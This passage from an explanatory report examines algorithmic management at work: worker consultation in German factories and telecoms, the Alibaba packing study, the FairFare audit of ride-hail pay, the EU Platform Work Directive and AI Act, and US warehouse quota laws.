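The right to challenge seems the more promising half. Adding mentoring to the objective would make it more complete, but the software would have to read far more of what workers write and say to each other. Colleagues who know their comments affect pay may also start trading compliments, as Goodhart's law would predict. Employers could instead leave mentoring out of the score and, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, tie less pay to the remaining measures.

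### Questions to ask about a deployment

The following questions help to decide whether a deployment serves its operator, its workers, both or neither.

1. **What does the target leave out?** Compare what the software counts with what the job requires and what it risks. If good work or an injury would leave the score unchanged, the target is incomplete, and a large bonus or penalty makes that more dangerous.
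2. **Does anyone measure the harm?** Output figures can't answer this. Look for injury rates, exhaustion and pay per hour logged on, preferably from somebody who doesn't answer to the operator.
3. **What did the operator do when it learned of a problem?** A firm that corrected the target had a faulty system. If it kept the target, the fault lies in the firm's priorities, and better software won't remove it.
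4. **Would the harm remain if people did the same job as the software?** If so, the remedy is a different target, whoever enforces it. If not, the software itself needs to change.
5. **Who can change the result?** It helps if a worker can get a wrong record corrected. She also needs some way to contest the target, because an accurate record can still show her failing to meet an unreasonable one.
6. **What did workers know when they agreed, and what else could they have done?** Agreement counts for more if they could see the target and its risks in advance and had a decent alternative.
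7. **At what point would the operator slow down?** Ask for a figure, such as an injury rate or a number of repetitions per shift, and for the name of the person who must act on it. An operator with no such figure has given its software no reason to stop before the worker's physical limit.

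## Workers help design the software: an experiment in three German factories and related practice

A firm can act on those questions most easily before it installs a system, while it can still change the targets and decide who sees the data. Workers can answer some of them better than managers, since they know which tasks produce no scans and why some calls run long. But firms may worry that consulting workers will reduce the extra output they expect from the software.

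### The OECD experiment

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms that tested whether consultation can improve jobs without giving up the gains from algorithmic management. The participants were workers, managers and members of the works councils, which employees elect and which have legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes a veto.

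The participants used a computer simulation of algorithmic management software, in which changes to the software's design affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. According to a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2025), participants explored different design features and then tried to agree as a group on one set. They settled on a design that, in their judgment, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

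In a hypothetical example, a factory is buying software to assign assembly tasks. The software can fix the order of tasks or let workers choose from the next five, and it can report times for each worker or only for the team.

| Design | Output compared with no software | Workers' rating of the job, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No software | | 6 |
| Fixed order, individual times | +10% | 4 |
| Fixed order, team times | +9% | 5 |
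| Choice of task, individual times | +9% | 6 |
| Choice of task, team times | +8% | 8 |

A manager who looks only at output would choose a fixed order with individual times. If workers helped choose, the group might settle on a choice of task with team times. Both sides would then be better off than with no software, but the firm would lose two points of output compared with the manager's first choice. Fewer resignations might make up that loss, but a firm that can install whatever it likes has little reason to find out. A works council with a veto can make it consider the other designs.

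The experiment shows that such agreements are possible, but not how often firms would reach them. Three manufacturers in one country are a small sample, and firms that let researchers run the experiment may already get on well with their works councils. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

The finding also depends on participants' opinions of a design they had just negotiated, and people tend to think well of a deal they helped to make. A simulation can't show whether output would hold up on a real production line, or whether workers would have back pain after a year. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore go too far when they write that consultation preserved the productivity gains. A stronger test would be to randomly assign sites to use either the negotiated design or the supplier's standard version, and then compare output, injuries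 and resignations.

### What German works councils have negotiated

Works councils at the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom have bargained over real systems, including those in its call centres. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Labour Organization, describes the agreements. The councils have a strong position because German law requires their consent to technology that monitors employees' performance or behaviour.

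| Issue | What the Deutsche Telekom agreements require |
|---|---|
| Buying a system | Management consults the works council first, and a joint committee decides whether the risk to employees calls for formal negotiations |
| An individual's performance data | Employees see their own and choose whether to share them, and team leaders may not ask |
| Data for managers | Figures cover groups of at least five employees |
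| Listening to calls | Rules limit when team leaders may listen and for how long |
| Emotions | The company may not use speech analytics to monitor them |
| Oversight | A group with equal numbers from the works council and the employer reviews analytics tools |

If Leila, the invented bank agent, worked under these rules, her manager would see her group's average but could not ask for her own figure. But a minimum group size alone does not hide individuals. If six agents average 85 and five of them average 90, the totals are 510 and 450, so anyone who can see both averages can work out that the sixth agent scored 60. The company's agreement on workforce analytics addresses this by requiring databases that allow no conclusions about individual employees.

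One drawback of the rules is that a manager who cannot see individual scores may miss an agent who is struggling and too embarrassed to say so. At IBM's German operation, a 2020 agreement instead sorts uses of AI by risk. It allows software to recommend training to an employee when only that person and their direct supervisor can see the recommendation. It prohibits automated decisions with immediate effects on employees unless a person oversees them. Uses in between, such as career planning, may need negotiation. A council of AI experts and representatives of both sides hears complaints and can correct the software's recommendations.

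Works councillors at both companies told the researchers that the agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the software. The councillors had negotiated the agreements, so they had reason to judge them favourably. A firm can also benefit, because an agreed procedure lowers the risk that the works council will oppose an expensive system after the firm has paid for it.

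Agreements in other German firms are narrower. After a dispute that went to an arbitration board, Amazon's Alexa business agreed in 2020 not to use algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss people. At a logistics company, the works council won a promise that management would not use new warehouse software to raise performance targets or cut jobs, so faster work would not lead to higher targets. But workers had no continuing role in running the system, because the people who operated it knew far more about it than they did. Works councils at an engineering firm and a food-delivery company also struggled to understand the software they were supposed to oversee.

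Doellgast, Wagner and O’Brady compared call centres at a German and a Norwegian telecoms company and found that worker representatives at both protected workers' privacy and discretion. The Norwegian union had a different source of power, the data protection authority. When management began recording workers' computer screens and the two sides could not agree, the union went to the authority, which ruled the monitoring unlawful. Doellgast told Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, that the ruling brought management back to negotiations.

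### When packers ignore the algorithm

Firms can also learn from how workers respond to the software's instructions. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm specifies which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, mainly to use as much of the box's volume as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that these departures made packing slower.

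Sun and colleagues identify two ways packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and has a better solution. For example, a packer can feel that a padded coat will squash flat. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instruction exactly. A plan that fills nearly every corner of a box may require turning each item to a precise angle, and using a bigger box is easier.

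Sun and colleagues treated both kinds of deviation as evidence about the algorithm rather than as disobedience. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

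Alibaba's instructions moved closer to what the packers would have done, although the packers did not design anything and nobody had to ask them. Alibaba could learn what they preferred only because they were able to take a different box from the one prescribed. Some tricks in Amazon's warehouses may be useful in the same way. A worker who scans ten copies of a book in a row and then shelves them together has arguably found a better method than the one the software assumes.

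However, the measured gain went to the firm. Packers benefit from a quicker job only if the firm doesn't raise their targets to match, and a promise like the logistics company's would help prevent such an increase.

### Team figures, visible criteria and coaching

When a firm sets a goal for a team rather than for each person, the members can decide how to divide the work. The German rule on groups of five encourages team goals, because a manager who sees only an average can hardly enforce individual targets. But a team goal can also shift pressure onto colleagues. Suppose five pickers share a target of 1,500 items an hour, and one with a sore shoulder can manage only 200. The other four must each pick 325 instead of 300. Friends may do this gladly for a week, but after two months they may want the fifth person gone. A team goal works better if the team can get it lowered when somebody is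 hurt.

Unions have also negotiated over the criteria that software uses to make decisions. An agreement for Spain's chemical industry requires employers to tell workers' representatives which parameters and rules an AI system uses when it affects working conditions or access to jobs. The American delivery company UPS has promised drivers data from a new payroll system so that they can check how it calculates their pay. Such information helps workers find errors. In Britain, the GMB union's agreement with the delivery company Hermes went further by requiring Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that workers received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them.

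Other agreements allow a firm to collect data on individuals but restrict how it uses the data. The delivery company Parcelforce agreed with the Communication Workers Union in 2021 that it would use data on drivers' braking, accelerating and cornering to correct and improve their driving, not to discipline them. Local union representatives get the same training on the system as depot managers, so they can argue about the data on equal terms. The 2023 UPS contract is weaker. It bars location tracking and forward-facing cameras as the sole basis for discipline, but managers can still use them as supporting evidence.

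Parcelforce's rule protects drivers better, but the company gives up evidence that could matter if someone drives dangerously. A firm could reasonably make an exception for serious safety cases and still keep ordinary scores out of discipline and pay. A union representative told Doellgast and colleagues that the UPS terms had reduced micromanagement and encouraged coaching. This is only one side's account, but it fits the phone-sales experiment, in which people felt more autonomy when an algorithm analysed their calls to help them develop than when it did so to evaluate them.

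### Drivers who pool their records

Uber drivers have no works council, and the company does not negotiate its pay formula with them. Some drivers have instead collected data to check what the software does. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, built a tool with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate the share of the passenger's price that the platform keeps. Drivers open the web application on their phones and agree to share data, and it then collects records from their accounts. The union can use many drivers' records to tell whether one driver's bad week was typical, which a driver can't do alone.

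*FairFare* gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Samantha Dalal, one of the researchers, shared a preliminary result with More Perfect Union, a news outlet that campaigns for workers. The platforms' most common share was about 53 percent on trips with surge pricing, when high demand pushes up the fare, and about 46 percent on other trips.

Suppose a trip that ordinarily costs the passenger $20 costs $30 during a surge. At these shares, the driver receives $10.80 for the ordinary trip and $14.10 during the surge. The driver gets $3.30 of the extra $10, and the platform gets $6.70. Drivers earn more per trip during a surge, but they get much less of the increase than they might expect.

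These shares are higher than those in other research. The National Employment Law Project's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025) cites a Columbia Business School estimate that Uber kept 42 percent of fares by late 2024, up from roughly 32 percent when upfront pricing began. The Colorado shares may be higher because the drivers were few and had volunteered, local insurance costs may differ, and the most common share need not equal the average. The difference between surge and ordinary trips is more informative than the shares themselves, since both figures come from the same project. It also resembles a finding in the British audit of 258 drivers' records, that Uber tended to keep a larger share of more expensive trips.

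Such audits check the software after it has paid people, so they give workers evidence but no control. Organisers told the researchers that *FairFare* had helped influence advocacy at state level. Unions may need such projects more in future because, according to NELP, Uber published its overall share of fares every quarter only until 2025.

### Consultation that comes too late or leaves workers out

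Employers often consult workers when little is left to decide, as Pannini and Benassi found in British call centres. By then the firm has signed a contract, and changing the software may mean paying the supplier again. To prevent this, Royal Mail's 2020 agreement with the Communication Workers Union requires consultation while a system is still a concept. Trials can last no more than 90 days, and the two sides use success criteria set in advance. If those criteria included exhaustion or injuries as well as output, a system that hurt people could fail its trial.

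Firms may also consult the wrong people. Most firms in the OECD's survey of managers reported consulting workers, but TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that these firms consulted mainly managers. Managers who will use a dashboard to track workers can't say what it is like to be tracked. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* also calls for research on how well firms' safeguards work, including consultation.

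Many workplaces have no worker representatives to consult. Greco reports Doellgast's warning that many German workers have no collective agreement or only a weak works council. Unions can sometimes win a say without a works council. In 2018, members of the Las Vegas Culinary Union were ready to strike over technology, and 34 casino resorts accepted a process for bargaining over new systems while the contract was in force. But few workers have that much bargaining power, and pickers who rarely talk to one another on shift would find it hard to build.

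The lack of representation may help to explain differences between countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) finds links between digital management and worse jobs almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while results for Western EU countries are generally neutral. It concludes that labour market institutions are important in preventing harm. This is plausible, but the two groups of countries also differ in wages, industries and kinds of firm, and a cross-country comparison can't fully separate these influences.

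The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes checklists, plans for when to negotiate, and moderated discussions of what a system should do. These tools would let a works council take part before the technical choices are fixed. But they are no use in a firm without a works council, and a council that bargains hard may worry about competitors whose staff have no such protection. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour-law institute at the same union-linked foundation, argues that works councils are doing their best but that standards covering more than one company are indispensable in the medium term (Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*).

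## Remedies in law: the EU Platform Work Directive, quota laws and what they leave out

Agreements like Deutsche Telekom's protect only people who have a works council or a union, but legislation can also protect workers who have neither. The main example is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). It covers platforms that organise paid work at customers' request and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These include ride-hailing apps, food delivery apps and websites that hand out small online tasks, but not sites that only advertise tradespeople such as plumbers. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls the directive's rules on software the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency.

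### How the presumption of employment works

Many platform workers have contracts that call them self-employed, so they have no right to sick leave, paid holidays or a minimum wage. Jonas, an invented courier in Lithuania, has such a contract, but the app sets his pay and offers him less work when he refuses orders. Under Article 5 of the directive, he or his representatives can go to court and point to facts that indicate direction and control. The court must then presume that he is an employee unless the platform proves that he is genuinely self-employed. This helps Jonas because he doesn't have the platform's records or algorithms.

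National law still decides which facts indicate control. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control and treated any two as enough, but the final text has no list, so couriers who use the same app in different countries could get different results. The presumption doesn't apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to apply it there, and it covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

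The Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. If that share holds for the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU, about 8.6 million people are misclassified. The presumption of employment makes their cases easier to win, but somebody still has to start each one. National authorities must act when they suspect a worker has the wrong status, so enforcement depends heavily on how many inspectors they employ.

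### What platforms may collect and must explain

The directive also regulates the software. Article 7 bars platforms from processing data on a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting data while the person is not working or offering to work. Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether somebody will join a union or strike, or to infer traits such as ethnicity, health or religion. They may check a driver's selfie against the photo on file, but they may not search a database of faces to identify the driver. According to the preamble, platforms can't get around data rules by asking workers for consent, because few workers are free to refuse.

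Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive covers more than the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which applies to voices but probably not to transcripts. If Leila, the bank agent, took calls through a platform, the platform could not legally rate her mood from her voice or from transcripts. Amazon's Atlas model, which forecasts where workers are likely to organise, would be hard to defend under Article 7 if it relies on personal data. But the directive covers only platform work, so it protects neither Leila, who works for a bank, nor Amazon's warehouse pickers.

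Article 9 requires platforms to tell people which automated systems they use, what data those systems process, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. For decisions on matters such as pay and trip offers, platforms must disclose the main parameters, their relative importance and how the person's behaviour affects the result. Platforms must give workers a concise version by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions, and the full details on request.

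Under the directive, a driver who suspects that refusing trips leads to fewer offers should get an answer, but not a rate per mile. If a platform explained that distance counts for half of the price, demand for 30 percent and the driver's record for 20 percent, nobody could work out the pay for a particular trip from those figures. Drivers could test them against many trips, though, and the directive makes this easier by letting people have their work data sent directly to a third party, such as a union. Drivers could also take their ratings to a rival platform, so they would lose less by leaving.

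### Who must decide, and how quickly

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Unlike the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions, even for a short suspension. If a passenger reports a drunk driver at three in the morning, software can alert staff, but a person on duty has to block the account. That seems a reasonable requirement for a large platform, though it could be a burden for a small one.

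The staff who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Every two years, the platform must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how its automated decisions affect people.

Article 11 of the directive gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports. This is broader than the Amsterdam appeal court's ruling, which limited explanations to fully automated decisions. Platforms must also provide a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. Such a contact could have helped Aiesha, who phoned Uber about eight times over a rejected licence.

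If a platform suspends Jonas on 1 March, it must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If he asks for a review on 3 March, it must reply by 17 March. If the suspension violated his rights, the platform must correct it by 15 March, two weeks after the decision, or compensate him if it can't. The drafting is awkward, because the deadline for correcting a suspension can fall before the deadline for answering him. Both deadlines are far shorter than the 111 days that the median reinstated driver waited in Seattle.

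The platform's own staff carry out this review, whereas Washington State's procedure can end with a panel that includes a neutral member. A worker who disagrees with the answer must go to court or use another dispute procedure. Courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information.

### Pressure, consultation and fines

Article 12 prohibits platforms from using their software in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. Platforms must assess the risk of accidents, physical strain and psychosocial harm. The directive doesn't define undue pressure, so courts will have to decide whether it covers a six-second countdown or a bonus that depends on one more trip.

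Under Article 13, platforms have to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change algorithmic management systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The representatives cannot veto these decisions, so they have less power than a German works council. Platforms also have to provide a private channel where workers can talk to each other and to their representatives, and may not monitor it. This could help drivers compare pay, which the players in the Minecraft experiment could not do.

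Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can lead to fines up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A deadline that most states missed

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

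The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. A court in Berlin should interpret existing German law in line with the directive where it can, but it cannot apply Article 11 to a platform. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies without national legislation, and drivers in Berlin can still rely on its Article 22.

The Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take them to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistleblower directive. It fined Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day, or about €7.2 million a year, over a directive on work-life balance. Governments may have a stronger financial reason to comply, since the Commission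 estimated that wrong employment status costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions, an average of nearly €150 million for each member state.

According to Stawiska, unions also warn that some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason for reducing protection, but a government could reduce it anyway and give a different reason.

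### People the directive leaves out

The directive leaves out most of the people in the best-known cases of algorithmic management. Amazon's pickers and BT's call-centre agents work for conventional employers. British drivers and the Texan drivers who feared losing their accounts work outside the EU.

The directive's rules on data, information and human decisions cover genuinely self-employed platform workers, but those on undue pressure and consultation do not. Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on suspensions. If a platform proved that Jonas was self-employed, it would also escape the duty not to put undue pressure on him. This gives platforms a reason beyond the cost of holiday pay to fight the presumption of employment in court.

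Platforms may also hire people through other firms. Article 3 requires governments to give those workers the same protection, and the Commission must pay particular attention to intermediaries when it reviews the directive by December 2029.

### The AI Act's duties for employers

The EU's AI Act covers conventional employers too. It classes AI as high-risk when firms use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Most of the duties fall on the companies that supply such systems, which must manage risks, test accuracy and keep technical documentation. Employers have fewer duties, and Pape (2026) mentions two in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament. They must inform workers before using a high-risk system and ensure human oversight. People can also ask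 for an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

Much algorithmic management software only follows rules written by people, so it falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. The table shows how the main laws would apply to three kinds of worker in the EU.

| Worker | GDPR | AI Act, from December 2027 | Platform Work Directive |
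|---|---|---|---|
| Picker whose scanner sends an alert after ten minutes without a scan | Yes | Probably not, because a fixed time limit is not AI | No |
| Agent whose calls a language model scores | Yes | Yes, as a high-risk system | No |
| Driver whose platform uses AI to evaluate drivers and assign trips | Yes | Yes, as a high-risk system | Yes, once national law is in place |

The picker has the least protection, although the alert can lead to the same warning as a sophisticated model. Data protection law can limit how long an employer keeps the record, as it did in Amazon's French case, but it was not written to determine whether a target is reasonable. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore argue that a system can comply with the GDPR and still put excessive pressure on workers.

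### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has promised to address this gap in a Quality Jobs Act. It had not published a proposal by the end of November 2026, when Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Commission would adopt one in early December. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for action. The one on algorithmic management aims to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The others are health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, notes that it is not yet clear whether the Commission will propose one directive or several laws.

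The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding rules. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, it objects that the Commission often lists non-legislative options, which the ETUC expects to change little. The European Parliament has been closer to the unions' position. In December 2025 it called for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces that would cover transparency, human oversight and consultation, and protect workers' autonomy and mental health. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, adopted its own opinion on the subject in March.

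The health and safety part could matter as much to pickers as the part on algorithms. EU employers already have a general duty to prevent risks at work, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) finds no EU law that sets specific requirements on psychosocial risks for all workers. Belgium, Sweden and Finland have binding national rules, while Ireland relies on guidance. In a 2025 survey by the EU's workplace safety agency, 48 percent of workers said digital tools set the speed or pace of their work. A rule on pace would apply whether the tool was a language model or a timer.

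### American quota laws

American states have regulated warehouse targets more directly. California's AB 701, which took effect in 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act followed in 2023, and Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

Under California's law, employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and of what could happen to anyone who misses it. They can't discipline people for missing a quota they never disclosed, or enforce one that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the time it takes to walk there) or following safety law. A worker who believes that a quota has caused a violation of these protections can request 90 days of their own speed data. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of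 the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

These rules would help the Amazon workers who found out that the company was timing them only when a manager quoted their rate. They do less to limit the rate itself. A warehouse could set a quota of 350 items an hour, or 3,150 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, and comply by disclosing the figure and leaving time for breaks and the toilet. Its pickers would still handle 62 percent more items than the limit of 1,940 that Amazon's Elderwand team proposed. The ban on quotas that violate safety law offers limited help, because Congress repealed the federal ergonomics standard in 2001 and no national rule now limits repetitions.

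Minnesota's quota law requires the state to investigate when a site's injury rate is at least 30 percent above its industry's average. California's threshold is 50 percent, and officials there decide whether to investigate. Amazon's national rate in 2023 was 36 percent above the average for all warehouses, so a typical Amazon site would have met Minnesota's threshold but not California's. New York added a second law in 2025 that requires large warehouse employers to assess jobs for risks such as rapid pace and repetitive movement, and to reduce those risks.

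In the best-known enforcement case, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 violations. Amazon appealed and said that it has no fixed quotas. The law defines a quota as a required speed or number of tasks that workers can be punished for missing. If a company could avoid that definition by comparing workers with one another instead of with a published number, the slowest 5 percent would still risk a warning but would not know in advance how fast they had to work.

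The fine shows that officials will enforce the notice requirement, but it is weak evidence of whether quotas have fallen or workers are safer. Amazon's injury rate has declined since 2019, but so has the national rate, and most states have no quota law. A useful test would compare injuries and pick rates at similar warehouses on either side of a state border, before and after one state's law took effect.

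### Bills on automated discipline

California's legislature also passed a bill on dismissal by software in 2025. SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. When an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review the decision and look at other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools.

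The complaint about notices has some merit. If an employer has to notify workers of every scheduling program and spreadsheet, they may stop reading the notices. A rule that a person must examine the evidence before dismissing anyone doesn't have that problem, since dismissals are much rarer than automated decisions.

In Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2023 would have barred employers from relying only on software for employment decisions. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act of 2024 would have regulated quotas nationally and required OSHA to write an ergonomics standard, which could have made the ban on unsafe quotas more concrete. Neither bill became law in the Congress that first considered it.

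### The international treaty

The International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions set international labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work in June 2026. The draft that delegates debated in 2025 included duties to tell workers about automated systems and to provide human review of decisions such as suspensions.

Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify the new treaty because it would set minimum standards for platform workers worldwide. It could matter most outside the EU, but a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States has ratified fewer than 20 of the International Labour Organization's conventions, so American drivers will probably depend on state law for some time. Like the directive, the treaty covers platform work, so pickers and call-centre agents depend on other rules.

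### Which tool reaches which harm

These laws rely on different tools, and each tool deals with only some of the harms in the cases.

| Tool | Example | Harm it can reduce | Harm it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's quota notices, Article 9 of the directive | Secret targets and unexplained pay | Injuries from a target that everyone knows |
| Bans on data | Article 7 of the directive | Mood scores, forecasts of union activity | Harsh targets based on permitted data |
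| Human review | Articles 10 and 11 of the directive | Wrong records and mistaken deactivations | Punishment for missing an unreasonable target |
| Limits on pace | A maximum number of movements per shift, which Amazon's researchers proposed | Strain and exhaustion | Low pay and unfair dismissal |
| Bargaining rights | German works councils' right to consent to monitoring | Potentially any of these | Harm to workers who have no representatives |

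Disclosure is the easiest tool to write into law, but it helps mainly when workers can act on the information. A driver who learns that a platform pays less on Sunday evenings can stay at home, while a warehouse picker who learns her quota can only meet it, complain or resign. Human review corrects mistakes in applying a rule, but if a picker did reach only 88 percent of her target, a conscientious reviewer will confirm it.

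A limit on pace addresses injuries directly, yet lawmakers have used this tool least. It is hard to set one limit for every job, because a safe pace for light parcels may be too fast for cases of water, and the Elderwand estimate applied only to pickers at robotic sites. Lawmakers could instead require each employer to measure the risk, set a limit and slow the work when injuries exceed a stated rate. Minnesota's injury threshold comes close, but exceeding it leads to an investigation and does not automatically slow the work.

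Bargaining rights can cover the most issues, because representatives can negotiate over targets, data and pay together. But these rights take the longest to have an effect where unions are weak. The directive provides private communication channels and paid experts to help, but it gives workers' representatives no power to refuse a system.

### Employers' objections

Pape reports that the employers' group BusinessEurope warns that excessive regulation could harm the EU's competitiveness. The group considers job quality in Europe generally good and thinks the Commission should focus on conditions that help firms create productive jobs.

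The cost of compliance depends on which rights workers use. If a platform with 10,000 couriers suspends 2 percent of them a year and spends an hour reviewing each case, the reviews take 200 hours. But the right to an explanation covers any decision that software takes or supports, potentially including the price of every order. If each courier receives 2,000 orders a year and queries one in a thousand, and each answer takes ten minutes, the platform would need more than 3,300 hours, or about two full-time employees. A firm of this size could afford that, and it could reduce the number of queries by showing how it calculated the price alongside each offer. A start-up with 50 couriers would have fewer queries but would still need trained staff and legal advice. The directive makes some allowance for small firms, such as letting countries require them to update information about their workforce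 less often.

Firms also say that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people cheat. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, which reveals less than the code or the exact formula would. Courts that order the disclosure of confidential evidence must also be able to protect it. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's and Ola's trade secrets. Even in fraud cases, a platform can tell a worker which trip looked suspicious without revealing the threshold it uses to detect fraud.

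The complaint about overlapping rules is partly justified. A delivery platform that uses AI to rate employed couriers may have to complete a data protection assessment, a safety assessment and an evaluation of its decisions every two years, and also meet the AI Act's duties. Much of the evidence would be the same. Letting firms meet several duties with one assessment would save money without weakening anyone's rights, and Pape reports that the Commission may simplify the administrative burden and clarify how the laws fit together. Removing a law because it overlaps with another would be riskier, since data protection, safety and labour law address different aspects of the same system.

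A law that binds every firm in a country removes works councils' worry about domestic rivals with no such protection, but foreign competition still matters, more in some industries than in others. Ride-hailing can't move abroad to escape the rules, and warehouses that promise next-day delivery have to stay fairly close to their customers. Call centres can move, and thousands of agents in the Philippines already answer calls from American firms' customers. A strict European rule on scoring calls could therefore send some of the work to places without such limits.
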